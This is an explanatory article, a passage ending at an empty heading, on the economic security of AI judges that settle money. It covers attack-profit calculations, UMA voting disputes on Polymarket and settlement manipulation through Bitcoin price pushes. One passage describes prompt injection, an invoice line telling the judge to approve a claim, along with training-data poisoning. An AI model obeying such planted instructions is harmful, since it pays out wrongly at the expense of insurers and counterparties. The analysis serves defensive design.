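# Economic security of AI judges that control money or resources

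## What does it mean for an AI judge to be economically secure?

An AI judge is an AI model that decides, alone or as one stage of a procedure, who receives money or another resource. Companies and public bodies have begun to offer or use such models for settling bets, screening medical claims and drafting arbitration awards. Somebody usually stands to gain from a wrong ruling, so the safety of an AI judge depends partly on how much a wrong ruling is worth and how much it costs to obtain one. An AI judge is economically secure when no attack on it is profitable.

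Suppose a merchant insures a warehouse of coffee against flooding and files a claim for $100,000. The insurer's money sits in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and moves them automatically when its conditions are met. The program cannot access anything outside the blockchain because every computer in the network must be able to verify each computation for itself, and a query to an outside website could return different answers at different times (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). The smart contract therefore needs an oracle, a mechanism that supplies information about events outside the blockchain. The core of this oracle is an AI judge, which reads the merchant's photographs, the invoices and the local weather records, and answers yes or no.

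Anyone may dispute the ruling within two days by posting a bond, a deposit they forfeit if the dispute fails. A disputed ruling goes to a panel of human voters. Each voter has locked up a stake, money that guarantees honest conduct, and loses some or all of it for backing a wrong answer, a penalty called slashing. The last step is settlement, when the decision becomes final and the resulting payment is made.

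People with no connection to the coffee may also bet on the ruling. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise. Someone could open such a market on whether the insurer will pay this claim, and the merchant could bet in it.

In ordinary insurance, a person would probably review a claim of this size. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) describes AI systems that can pay small, straightforward claims automatically and route complex ones to human adjusters.

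### When an attack pays

Suppose now that the flood never happened and the merchant forges the evidence. Let *G* be the gain from corruption, the most that an attacker, with any allies, can earn from a wrong ruling, including bets placed elsewhere. One attempt costs *K* and succeeds with probability *p*. With probability *d* someone catches the attacker, who then pays a penalty *B*. On average an attempt brings in *pG* and costs *K* + *dB*, so an attack pays when

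*pG* > *K* + *dB*.

Suppose a set of forged papers costs $500 and fools the judge one time in twenty, the insurer catches one forger in five, and the penalty is $10,000. The left side is 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000. The right side is $500 + 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,500. The merchant makes $2,500 per attempt on average, even though nineteen attempts in twenty fail.

Dividing the right side by *p* gives the cost of corruption, which is what an attacker must spend or expect to lose to obtain the wrong ruling. Here it is $2,500 / 0.05 = $50,000, the average total for someone who keeps trying, under new names if necessary, until an attempt succeeds. Economic security requires this cost to be at least *G* for every attack anyone could make. With these numbers, the judge could safely decide claims of up to $50,000. To protect a claim of $100,000, the designers would have to halve the forger's success rate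 to 2.5%, raise the penalty to $22,500, or catch 45% of forgers instead of 20%.

Side bets can invalidate such a calculation. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that once the true outcome of a market becomes clear, contracts on the losing side may trade near zero. An attacker can buy them cheaply, force the wrong settlement and redeem them at full value. If the merchant finds sellers for 300,000 contracts at two cents each, *K* rises by $6,000 but *G* rises by $300,000. With the same claim and the same judge, the average profit per attempt rises from $2,500 to $11,500, and the penalty needed to remove it triples to $67,500.

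The inequality assumes an attacker who cares only about average profit, and it counts only penalties that someone can collect. If a forger has no assets or acts through an anonymous blockchain account, *B* is close to zero, and the cost of corruption in the example drops to $10,000.

Liu and colleagues define the condition exactly, but for human voters rather than AI judges. In their model, a coalition of voters may hold its own bets or take money from outside traders who hold bets. The coalition's payoff is its total gain from every market it corrupts, minus the stake it loses, and settlement is economically secure if no possible coalition has a payoff above zero. Rewards for honest voting and the cost of checking the evidence enter elsewhere in the model. The payoff is this simple because the model assumes that someone always appeals against a manipulated result and that the reviewer always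 slashes the right stake. In the symbols used here, *p* and *d* both equal one as soon as the coalition has enough votes, and a minimum stake for each market follows directly. The payoff is harder to calculate when the judge is an AI, because the AI has no stake to lose and its designers may not know *p* until somebody attacks.

### Why accuracy is not security

Suppose the AI judge rules correctly on 99% of ordinary claims. Out of 10,000 claims it gets about 100 wrong, some in favour of the claimant and some in favour of the insurer, and nobody chose which ones. If an attacker then finds wording that fools the model nine times in ten and uses it on ten false claims of $100,000 each, the insurer loses about $900,000. Accuracy over all 10,000 claims falls from 99% to 98.9%, which an auditor could easily attribute to chance.

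The two figures differ because accuracy is an average over the cases a judge happens to receive, whereas *p* in the inequality is the success rate on cases that an attacker designed to make the judge fail and had a financial reason to keep redesigning. A judge can be right in 99% of ordinary cases and still be wrong whenever somebody pays to mislead it. Published accuracy figures, such as Kota's 83.43% for the best combination of models on past questions from the American exchange Kalshi, come from judges that nobody was paying to mislead.

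Accuracy does affect security in one way, by setting a minimum for *p*. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of false claims, a false claim for $100,000 is worth $1,000 on average, even to someone with no skill in deceiving models. If filing costs $50 and carries no penalty, people will file false claims. A judge that wrongly accepted 15% of these $100,000 claims could still be economically secure if nobody could push that rate higher and each false claim cost its author at least $15,000 in expenses and expected penalties, though few claimants would want to use such a judge.

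Liu and colleagues also distinguish benign errors, such as a good-faith misreading of the rules, from manipulation. In the records they studied from Polymarket, a large prediction market, more than half of the challenges arose because someone had proposed an outcome before the specified time. A second look by honest voters corrects such mistakes but does little against someone who has bought the voters. Liu and colleagues therefore call a wrong settlement "a security failure with financial impact" and not just an inaccuracy. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, likewise lists resistance to manipulation and reasonable accuracy as separate requirements in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*.

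### Where AI judges held such power in 2026

The clearest case of a model that rules alone is Delphi, a platform where anyone can trade on the answers to questions and an AI judge decides which answers are correct. Gensyn, which runs a network for decentralised AI computing, launched it on 22 April 2026, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). Gensyn's *Building Delphi* describes it as live on the company's main network and open for trading. Delphi is also an example of a model that controls funds, because its ruling determines who is paid from the pool of traders' money. Winnings come entirely from that pool, and each market is a separate smart contract that Gensyn cannot rewrite after launch.

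Humans sign off on the work of AI models that screen claims. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a pilot called WISeR began in six American states on 1 January 2026. Patients there on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, invited them to use AI. A clinician must confirm every refusal.

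Arbitration has gone less far. *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced that the American Arbitration Association had opened an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 to two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. The model generates an outcome and a human arbitrator reviews it. The AI arbitrator had not issued an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association expects to extend the tool to higher-value fields such as consumer and employment law, which would raise *G*. Some arbitrators may already rely on models without any such scheme. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance on AI, and the question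 of how to detect such reliance when the text contains no glaring errors.

### Four points of attack

An attacker can target the evidence, the model and its instructions, the people who vote or hear appeals, or the operator. The cost of corruption is the cost of the cheapest attack, so spending money to protect one target may add no security if another is still cheap to attack.

An AI judge can reason correctly and still rule wrongly if the evidence is forged, as with fake photographs of a flooded warehouse. The a16z crypto essay describes a market on territorial control in Ukraine that settled according to an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. An AI judge that relied on the same map would have been just as exposed. Some platforms let interested parties supply the evidence directly. *Prediction markets get a new twist* (Randall, 2026) describes Verifact, a start-up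 that runs markets on disputed facts about the past, such as whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Traders may submit evidence, which the company screens for relevance and verifiability. Its settlement system also uses signals from the trading itself, so a trader has two ways to influence the outcome, and nobody can appeal against it afterwards. It is unclear whether an AI model rules alone at Verifact, but the exposure would be similar if people weighed the evidence.

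An attack on the model and its instructions might be a line of small print in one of the merchant's invoices that tells the model to approve the claim. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input to make it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. An attacker could also try to plant material in a future model's training data, though Hall considers this costly and uncertain. Gensyn's trials of Delphi showed that "the cheapest way to get a wrong settlement is a vague prompt", and the company now gives the people who create markets a template for each subject. But the creator still picks the model from a list, writes the substance of the prompt, and keeps a position in the market, so the person who drafts the judge's instructions can profit from the ruling. Gensyn presents vagueness as a source of mistakes, but a creator could also leave a prompt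 vague on purpose. The Block reports that the creator receives 1.5% of the trading volume once the market settles, or $1,500 on trades of $100,000. A large position that wins because of a bad ruling could bring in much more.

Human voters and appeal panels are meant to catch errors in earlier rulings, but they can be bribed, and some may have bet on the outcome. Polymarket sends disputed outcomes to a vote by holders of a token called UMA. Liu and colleagues note that this arrangement provides no independent check if someone manipulates the vote. They cite a market with about $7 million in trading volume that paid out in March 2025 on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States, although the two countries had not yet reached a qualifying agreement. People decided that case without an AI judge, but the same problem affects any AI judge whose rulings go to a vote on appeal, because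 an attacker who controls the vote does not need to fool the model.

The operator runs the model and may be able to change its version, instructions or records. On one tier of Delphi, anyone can rerun the model to check that it produced the published ruling, which guards against a dishonest operator but not against forged evidence. An operator may also have its own reason to prefer one answer. Under WISeR, the reviewing companies earn a share of the savings when they refuse a request or claim that does not meet Medicare's coverage rules. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out the safeguards, including a rule that a company loses its payment for a refusal if an appeal overturns it. That rule alone would not make wrongful refusals unprofitable. If, hypothetically, each refusal earned $200 and patients overturned one in ten, the company would keep an average of $180 per refusal and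 would never owe more than it had received. Deterrence has to come from the other safeguards: the clinician's review, audits, pay cuts for inaccurate decisions, the threat of removal from the programme, and the cost of handling resubmitted requests, which the company bears. Hanson reports that between January and March 2026, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. The letters do not establish that the payment formula caused those denials.

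## How have voters profited from disputes they were deciding?

Polymarket lets holders of the UMA token, most of them anonymous, settle disputed bets. Osipovich and Kessler (2026) report in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal article, that nothing prevents these holders from voting on their own wagers. The evidence concerns human voters, not AI judges. The votes and many of the bets are on public blockchains, so reporters can compare how holders voted with what they stood to gain.

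### From proposal to payment

UMA runs an optimistic oracle, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone disputes it in time. When a contract seems ready to settle, a proposer submits an answer with a bond, typically $750. Anyone then has two hours to dispute the answer by posting a bond of the same size, according to Polymarket. If nobody does, the contract pays out, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.

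A first dispute only restarts the process with a new proposal. If someone disputes the second proposal too, the question goes to the token holders, who vote after 24 to 48 hours of debate. One person can therefore force a vote by risking about $1,500, however much money the market holds. Under the rules in UMA's documentation, a disputer who turns out to be right receives half of the proposer's bond, which is about $375. Risk Labs, the company that maintains the oracle, now keeps a list of approved proposers for Polymarket. To qualify, an address must have made at least five Polymarket proposals in the past six months, with an accuracy above 95%. The list does not restrict who may dispute or vote.

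Voters must stake UMA tokens, and each staked token carries one vote. They have 24 hours to submit concealed votes and another 24 to reveal them. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a technical page on the voting system, voters must cast at least 5 million tokens, and 65% of all staked tokens must go to the same answer. If either condition isn't met, the vote "rolls" into another round, and after four rolls the question can be deleted.

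Some sources give the threshold as 50% because UMA used to require only a simple majority. OpenZeppelin (2022), a firm that audits smart contracts, described a system that needed a quorum and agreement from more than 50% of the votes. On 8 May 2025 UMA announced that it had raised the requirement to 65%, and its documentation now gives that figure. The change raised the corruption threshold, which is the share of voting weight an attacker must control to decide the outcome. It also made obstruction easier, because holders of just over 35% of the staked tokens can now prevent any answer from passing.

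A voter who chooses the losing answer, or misses the vote, loses 0.1% of their stake to the voters on the winning side. At the $0.51 token price Barron's reported in May 2026, someone with a million staked tokens, worth $510,000, would lose $510, a trivial amount for a voter who votes falsely once to save a large bet. Stakers also earn newly issued tokens, recently about 17% a year, however they vote. UMA originally set the penalty so that a person who got every vote wrong would roughly cancel out those earnings, but votes have since become much more frequent. Polymarket disputes led to 354 votes in March 2026, and someone on the losing side every time would have lost about 30% of their stake that month.

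The voter loses that $510 only if the false answer fails. UMA defines the correct answer as the one that reaches the threshold, so successful attackers are not slashed and receive tokens taken from the honest voters who opposed them. UMA has no reviewer above the vote, unlike the system modeled by Liu and colleagues.

### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog post on prediction markets, the two governments seemed to reach a deal in February, but UMA's voters decided it did not count as a full agreement, and it later fell through. The question went to the voters again in March. There was still no qualifying agreement, and Polymarket had published a clarification that "Yes" was premature, but the voters settled the contract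 as "Yes".

Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* attributes the result to one large token holder, who cast a substantial number of "Yes" votes. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* describes a single holder with more than 25% of UMA's tokens who "forced" the outcome. Other accounts refer to about 25% of the votes, which would require far fewer tokens because many owners neither stake nor vote.

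Astral Codex Ten instead describes an organised group of people holding "Yes" contracts. In its account, they chose a time when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people would vote, then flooded the discussion with the argument that the February agreement had qualified after all. A Polymarket employee backed "No" two minutes before the deadline, too late for voters to change their votes. The company then reversed its position, and the final vote was 99% for "Yes".

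A quarter of the votes could not have produced a majority alone, even under the old rule. If the final figure of 99% is right, almost everyone else voted "Yes" too, and removing the large holder's votes would not have changed the result. This supports those who deny that one person captured the oracle, but the holder may still have influenced other voters. Voters earn tokens by siding with the majority, so a known block of 25% gives the others a reason to follow it. The sources do not show how many voted "Yes" for that reason and how many believed the argument about February.

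CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* reported that Polymarket defended the voting process. The company conceded that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users and our clarification", but said "this wasn't a market failure" and refused refunds. It had previously been more willing to contradict the voters. In 2024, it questioned their ruling on whether Barron Trump had been involved in a cryptocurrency and promised a "near-term solution", according to DL News' *Polymarket slams vote on Barron Trump, DJT token*. Barron's also found one case where Polymarket disagreed with a UMA vote and refunded traders.

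The $7 million in headlines about the attack is the trading volume, which counts a contract again each time it changes hands. The attackers' profit would depend on how many "Yes" contracts they held and what they had paid for them. None of these accounts gives either number, so nobody can compare the profit with the cost of the attack.

When UMA raised the threshold about six weeks later, it also began to display Polymarket's clarifications inside the voting application. If Astral Codex Ten's account is accurate, displaying the clarifications addresses the failure more directly than raising the threshold. A 99% vote would also have passed at the higher threshold of 65%, unless fewer than about two thirds of the staked tokens had been voted.

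### Voters with open bets

A May 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation used blockchain records to match UMA voters with Polymarket accounts. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, it linked at least 60% of active voters to such accounts and found that at least one voter had a direct stake in the outcome in about one in five disputes. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. Market Briefs, a financial newsletter, reports more than 300 disputes with interested voters in a year. The true figures may be higher, since a voter can bet from an account that nobody has connected to them.

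Gensyn also credits the Journal with finding that nine wallets control nearly half of the voting power, and adds that these wallets were on the winning side of nearly every dispute they voted in. Their owners may be good at recognising the right answer, but a group with that much voting power will usually win when its members agree, whether or not they are right. If the figure refers to staked tokens, the nine wallets together could block an answer under the 65% rule but could not impose one.

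Devor (2026) examined the votes themselves for Barron's in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*. In a random sample of 50 contracts that UMA voters had settled over four months, 36 had voters with live bets on the question. In every case, these people voted for the side they had bet on. That 72% is far above the Journal's one in five, possibly because Devor sampled only contracts that reached a vote, whereas the Journal's figure is a share of disputes, some of which may have ended before a vote. The two investigations may also have linked accounts differently.

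Voters whose bets and votes match perfectly may still be honest. Someone who reads the rules and concludes that the answer is "No" has good reason to buy "No" contracts and then vote "No". UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the votes in question "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Anyone with the blockchain data could test this by recounting without those votes, but the recount wouldn't measure any influence those voters had on others.

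Another market Devor describes shows how large that influence can be. About $12 million in contracts depended on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation that month. On the evening of 29 March, a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced support for "Yes" on Discord, a chat platform. The odds of "Yes" climbed as high as 96.5% without any fresh news. Polymarket then declared that credible reporting did not support "Yes", dozens of voters switched, and the market settled as "No". Two of the "No" voters had bets that paid out as a result.

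Trading continues during a vote, so a large voter can profit without winning the vote. Someone who bought "Yes" contracts before such an announcement and sold them near the peak would have made money even though "Yes" lost. Devor does not report that this voter did so. The test of economic security described earlier does not cover this kind of gain, because it counts only what an attacker can earn from a wrong ruling, and here the final ruling could be correct.

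UMA warns voters that some people in the discussion may be trying to influence the vote for profit. It also suggests that voters check their judgement against the market's odds, though it tells them not to vote on the odds alone. If an announcement by one large voter can move the odds, they may reflect only that voter's opinion. An AI model summarises the Discord discussion for voters and removes repeated arguments, but it does not check facts or recommend an answer.

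### Disputes without a clear answer

In Polymarket's best-known dispute, traders had bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He had vowed not to wear one until the war was over. Trading volume reached about $240 million. After he appeared in formal dress, the oracle first returned "Yes", according to Gensyn, and token holders then voted to overturn it to "No" on the ground that an earlier ruling had found a similar outfit not to be a suit.

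Both answers had support. UMA's voters were supposed to respect their own precedent, which favoured "No", and the consensus of the media, which had begun to use the word "suit". Astral Codex Ten reports that the voters switched sides several times. It also quotes a menswear writer who thought the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, although most people would not call it one.

If a voter with a large "No" position voted "No" in this market, an investigator could prove the conflict of interest from blockchain records but could not prove that the ruling was wrong, because a voter with no bet might have reached the same conclusion. In the minerals case, the error is fairly clear because there was no qualifying agreement, but who caused it and why remain in dispute. The Journal's figures on voters with bets should therefore not be read as a count of corrupt rulings.

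Several large disputes in 2026 arose from unclear wording. Osipovich and Kessler interviewed Garrick Wilhelm, a trader who had bet $567 against a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah. Other traders then argued that a truce between Israel and the Lebanese government counted as one. In June, a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" end to hostilities, as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*.

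In the same month, UMA's voters had to decide whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but did not disclose the sale until 1 June, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Some traders argued that the sale date should determine the outcome. Polymarket told voters in a bulletin that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify, and 98.6% of the voting power then backed "No", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Two traders sued Polymarket in New York the following month.

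Such a large majority does not mean the question was easy. In *Guessing Is Not Judging*, Hochgürtel (2026), a doctoral candidate in law at Oxford, argues that UMA pays people to predict the majority, which is a different task from finding the right answer. The system relies on what the game theorist Thomas Schelling called focal points, answers that people converge on without communicating. The truth is a focal point if most voters expect the others to be honest, but a shared prejudice or a mistaken reading of the rules can also be one. So can a bulletin from Polymarket, which voters almost always follow, according to Astral Codex Ten. Polymarket cannot formally override the vote, but its opinion often decides the result.

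Hochgürtel also argues that most disputes have no focal point, because parties to a case with an obvious answer would settle it themselves. This argument fits the suit market better than it fits the many challenges to premature proposals, which voters can usually settle by checking a timestamp.

Gensyn recommends addressing ambiguity with more precise contracts and manipulation with better voting mechanisms. The two problems are harder to separate in practice, because an attacker in an ambiguous market needs to persuade only voters who are already unsure, and nobody can prove afterwards that the result was false. More precise contracts would help, although Astral Codex Ten doubts that any set of rules can cover every possible event.

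### Does the token's value keep voters honest?

Polymarket told Barron's that slashing gives voters "strong financial disincentives" to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever else they own. But slashing takes only 0.1% of a stake, which is too little to deter these votes by itself. Defenders of the system also argue, as Astral Codex Ten explains, that the UMA token's value depends on people trusting the oracle and planning to use it, and falls if they expect another system to replace it. Everyone who owns the token therefore loses money when a false ruling damages that trust.

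The size of this loss depends on the voter's share of the tokens. Let *V* be the market value of all UMA tokens, *h* the share that a voter or coalition owns, and *f* the fraction by which a false ruling lowers the price. The loss is *hfV*, and a false vote that decides the outcome is profitable when the gain from it is larger. Devor put *V* at roughly $46 million in May 2026. If a false ruling cut the price by 20%, a holder of 1% of the tokens would lose $92,000 and a holder of 25% would lose $2.3 million. One trader in the Strategy market had placed $19,610 on "Yes" and stood to collect about $200,000. Someone with that bet and 1% of the tokens would have profited from helping "Yes" to win, even after a 20% fall in price. Other token holders would have borne most of the loss in token value.

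The deterrent has also shrunk because UMA's token has lost most of its value. A token cost $33.77 at its peak in February 2021 and $0.51 in May 2026, so the same percentage fall now costs its owner about one sixty-sixth as much. Over the year to March 2026, the number of votes on Polymarket disputes more than tripled. UMA acknowledges that if voters can be bribed cheaply, corruption could cost less than the profit it brings.

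The minerals case is the best test of the argument, because the ruling was important and fairly clearly wrong. If Gensyn is right about the large holder, the person with the most to lose from a fall in the token's price voted for the false answer anyway. Polymarket, UMA's main customer, kept using the oracle and sent it far more disputes a year later, so *f* may have been small, at least in terms of lost business. The token's long decline does not show that investors punished the ruling, since the price had been far higher in 2021 and many other things could have lowered it.

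Astral Codex Ten adds that an attack should attract defenders, who can buy tokens, vote for the truth and collect what the attackers forfeit. The penalty is too small for this to work well. Attackers with 10 million staked tokens, worth $5.1 million, would forfeit 10,000 tokens, worth $5,100, if they lost, and all the winning voters would share that amount.

The argument does fit most markets, which never go to a vote. Polymarket says that only 0.21% of its markets led to a UMA vote over twelve months. In the others, someone would probably have challenged a blatantly false answer, and its proposer would have lost the bond. But most voters would reject such an answer even if they gave no thought to the token's price. The argument is little help in the suit market, where a voter who wanted to protect the token's value had no obvious way to vote. Traders who thought "Yes" was correct lost confidence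 in the oracle when it settled on "No", and a "Yes" would have had the same effect on traders who thought "No" was correct.

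## How have traders profited by changing the evidence an automatic rule reads?

Some Polymarket contracts have no voters to bribe or persuade. A program reads the price of Bitcoin and pays whichever side that price favours, but a trader can still change the result by buying or selling enough Bitcoin to move the price. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found signs of such trading around a contract that lasts five minutes. They estimate that a small group of traders made $8.2 million from it in two months. A fixed rule, not an AI judge, decided these bets, and it worked as written.

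### A bet on the next five minutes

The contract pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price, and nothing otherwise. A new one opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August 2026, the starting and closing prices were single readings from Chainlink, an oracle network. Several data firms each calculate an average price across many exchanges, independent operators take the median of those averages, and the network publishes the median of the operators' results. This protects against one bad data source. But traders who profit from price gaps keep the exchanges within a few hundredths of a percent of each other, so a large enough purchase on Binance, the biggest exchange, can raise prices on the others and therefore the combined price.

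A manipulator buys "Up" contracts during the window. If Bitcoin is slightly below the line with ten seconds left, they buy enough of it to lift the price over the line, collect $1 per contract and sell the Bitcoin. Someone holding "Down" contracts does the reverse, selling Bitcoin to lower the price and then buying it back. This can work even though the Bitcoin market is much larger than the contract market, because the manipulator only has to move the price the remaining distance to the line. In half of all windows, Bitcoin moved less than 0.07% over the whole five minutes. In the median window, about 105,000 contracts changed hands on Polymarket, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance.

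The contract launched on 12 February 2026. Dai and colleagues compared the eight weeks after the launch with 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket offered any contract of this type. They measured order flow, the difference between what traders bought and sold, in each ten-second slice of every window. Before the launch, order flow in the last slice was similar to that in earlier slices. After the launch, order flow in the last slice relative to the rest of the window was about 50% higher than before.

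Something else might have changed between 2025 and 2026, so the researchers also compared windows within the later period. In about 6% of those later windows, the contract still traded between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, so a small push could decide the outcome. The final jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large in these windows as in the others.

About a tenth of the price movement in the last ten seconds also reversed within the next ten, as did about a quarter in the windows that were still close to even. There was no such reversal before the launch. A price change caused by real news should last, so the reversal suggests that some of the late trading carried no information. But most of the movement persisted for at least ten seconds, so the reversal can't show that manipulators caused all of it.

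### How often did a late push change the result?

Dai and colleagues looked for the windows most likely to contain a push by dividing the order flow in the last ten seconds by the typical flow earlier in the same window. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 windows, as manipulated. That cut-off is a convention and would have produced a top tenth even if nobody had manipulated anything, so "high-push" is a safer name. Final order flow averaged $1.7 million in these windows and $68,000 in the rest. High-push windows were more common at night and at weekends, when there is less trading and the same sum moves the price further.

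In ordinary windows, a favourite with at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the close lost 1% of the time. When a large push ran against it, it lost 34% of the time (about 104 of 304 windows). Pushes in the favourite's direction were almost as common, and those favourites rarely lost, so the loss rate across all high-push windows with such a favourite was about 19%.

These figures alone do not show intent, because a sudden large sale would hurt bets on "Up" whatever the seller's reason. They do show that a near-certain price gives little protection. A trader who buys "Up" at 95 cents with ten seconds left can still lose the whole 95 cents if someone else sells enough Bitcoin.

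### Who won, who lost, and how good is the estimate?

Dai and colleagues used public trading records to calculate the profit of each of the 243,155 wallets that traded the contract. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five high-push windows and made at least $2,000 across them. The 821 wallets that qualified made a total of $8.2 million in high-push windows, or about $5,100 per window, and $90,000 in all the others. In the high-push windows, market makers, who earn money by continuously offering to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million, and everyone else lost $7.6 million. The profit figures don't subtract exchange fees or whatever the manipulators lost on their Bitcoin trades.

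This method will find a profit even where there is no manipulation. If 243,000 people bet on coin tosses, some would be thousands of dollars ahead by luck, and the method would select them. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a wallet could qualify through luck or unrelated information. They recalculated the total with twenty combinations of thresholds and got between $4.1 million and $10.0 million, but every combination selects wallets by their profits, so the range does not measure the bias. The 821 wallets roughly broke even in other windows, but lucky gamblers would have done the same, so this does not rule out luck. The remaining traders' losses are not separate confirmation either, because one side's gain in these contracts is the other's loss, and removing the biggest winners leaves a group that lost.

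A later test gives a rough idea of how much selecting wallets by profit inflated the $8.2 million figure. After Polymarket changed the settlement rule, Dai and colleagues applied the same profit filter to the windows with the largest order flow over the whole final minute, where they found little evidence of manipulation. The filter still picked out 184 wallets with $1.1 million in profits, which they call "positive by construction". That is about $500 per window, a tenth of the rate in the main sample. Trading volume had fallen by then, so the inflation may be more than a tenth, but selection would need to have had a much larger effect in the earlier period to explain most of the $8.2 million. The comparison is imperfect because the 184 wallets also made $3.5 million in other windows, which suggests that many of them were simply good traders. A cleaner method would select wallets by their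 profits in half of the high-push windows and then add up their profits in the other half.

The market makers' results depend much less on this choice because the study identifies them mainly by how they trade. They earned $215 per ordinary window and lost $381 per high-push window.

### Could the late trades have been hedging?

A market maker who has sold many "Up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. Enough of this hedging near the close could push the price above the threshold without anyone intending to change the result.

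Dai and colleagues reply that a contract with a near-certain outcome barely responds to small changes in Bitcoin's price, so its seller has little to hedge, yet late pushes overturned the expected outcome of many such contracts. The timing also doesn't fit hedging, because market makers' exposure grew steadily through the window, whereas nearly all the Bitcoin buying came at the end. The average exposure was only about 1,350 contracts, which could lose at most about $1,400, so buying $1.7 million of Bitcoin to hedge it seems absurd.

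The size of the purchases is weaker evidence of manipulation than it looks, because a full hedge also requires a very large position when a tiny price change can turn a contract from worthless to $1. In the months before the rule changed, Bitcoin's price typically moved about 0.02% in the last ten seconds. By the standard formula for pricing options, someone who had sold 1,350 contracts at even odds would need about $2.6 million of Bitcoin at that point to be fully hedged, although trading costs would discourage most people from attempting it. The timing is better evidence, because anyone who hedged throughout the window would have started buying much earlier.

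The blockchain data company Allium (2026) reports that its head of research, Elton Shehdula, told Bloomberg the pattern looked real. Shehdula thought it was harder to establish whether the traders pushing the price on Binance were connected to the wallets collecting the winnings. The blockchain data do not show whether they were, but Binance's customer records might.

### Settlement on an average price

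Bloomberg reported the study on 15 July 2026, and two weeks later Polymarket announced a new rule. From 7 August the contract settled on prices averaged over 30 seconds instead of single readings, and from 14 August on 60-second averages. A push confined to the last ten seconds now moves the closing price only a sixth as far as it did under single readings.

Suppose a trader holds 9,000 "Up" contracts, close to the suspected manipulators' average combined holding at the end of a window with an upward push. With ten seconds left, Bitcoin is 0.02% too low for the contracts to pay. The trader can raise the price by that much by buying $1.7 million of Bitcoin, and loses 0.02% of this sum, or $340, when selling it again. The push makes the contracts pay $9,000 instead of nothing.

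If the contract instead settles on a 60-second average that is heading for the same shortfall, the trader must raise the price by 0.12% for the last ten seconds to raise the average by 0.02%. If the price moves in proportion to the amount bought, the trader must buy $10.2 million of Bitcoin and loses 0.12% of that, or $12,240. The push costs 36 times as much as before and still brings in only $9,000.

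The trader could instead hold the price up by 0.02% for the whole minute. If that took another $1.7 million of buying every ten seconds, it would cost about $2,040. But the trader would have to start a minute before the close, when ordinary trading could still move the price either way. If the push raised the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, it would gain the trader $1,800 on average, less than it cost. Someone with 20,000 contracts would gain $4,000 on average from the same push and make a profit. Averaging therefore raises the cost of corruption, but it secures the contract only while positions stay small enough.

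The change seems to have worked. Before it, the last-second jump in order flow was about 3.3 times as large in near-even windows as in others. Afterwards there was no detectable difference. When a large late push ran against a strong favourite, the favourite lost 27% of the time before the change and 2.5% after it, close to the 2.0% in ordinary windows. Some trading moved to earlier in the final minute, but it did not concentrate in the windows where a push could change the outcome.

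The drop in profits is more dramatic than the change in order flow, but it is weaker evidence. Using the same filter, Dai and colleagues identified 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in high-push windows during the 79 days before the switch. In an equally long period afterwards, those wallets made $8,000 in such windows. Traders who had just been lucky would also have done worse in a new period, and only 323 of the 921 wallets were still trading. The order flow is better evidence because it does not depend on which wallets the filter selected, but it cannot fully separate manipulators from hedgers, who also have less reason to trade at the last moment when the contract settles on an average.

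Longer contracts are also safer. In Dai and colleagues' model, pushing the price matters only when trading has left it very close to the contract's threshold, and the chance of this falls towards zero as more trading happens before the close. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same price source, but its launch raised final order flow by only about 7%, and the price did not fall back afterwards. American law requires Kalshi to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and in August 2026 it began offering fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver.

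### The Paris thermometer and the Ukraine map

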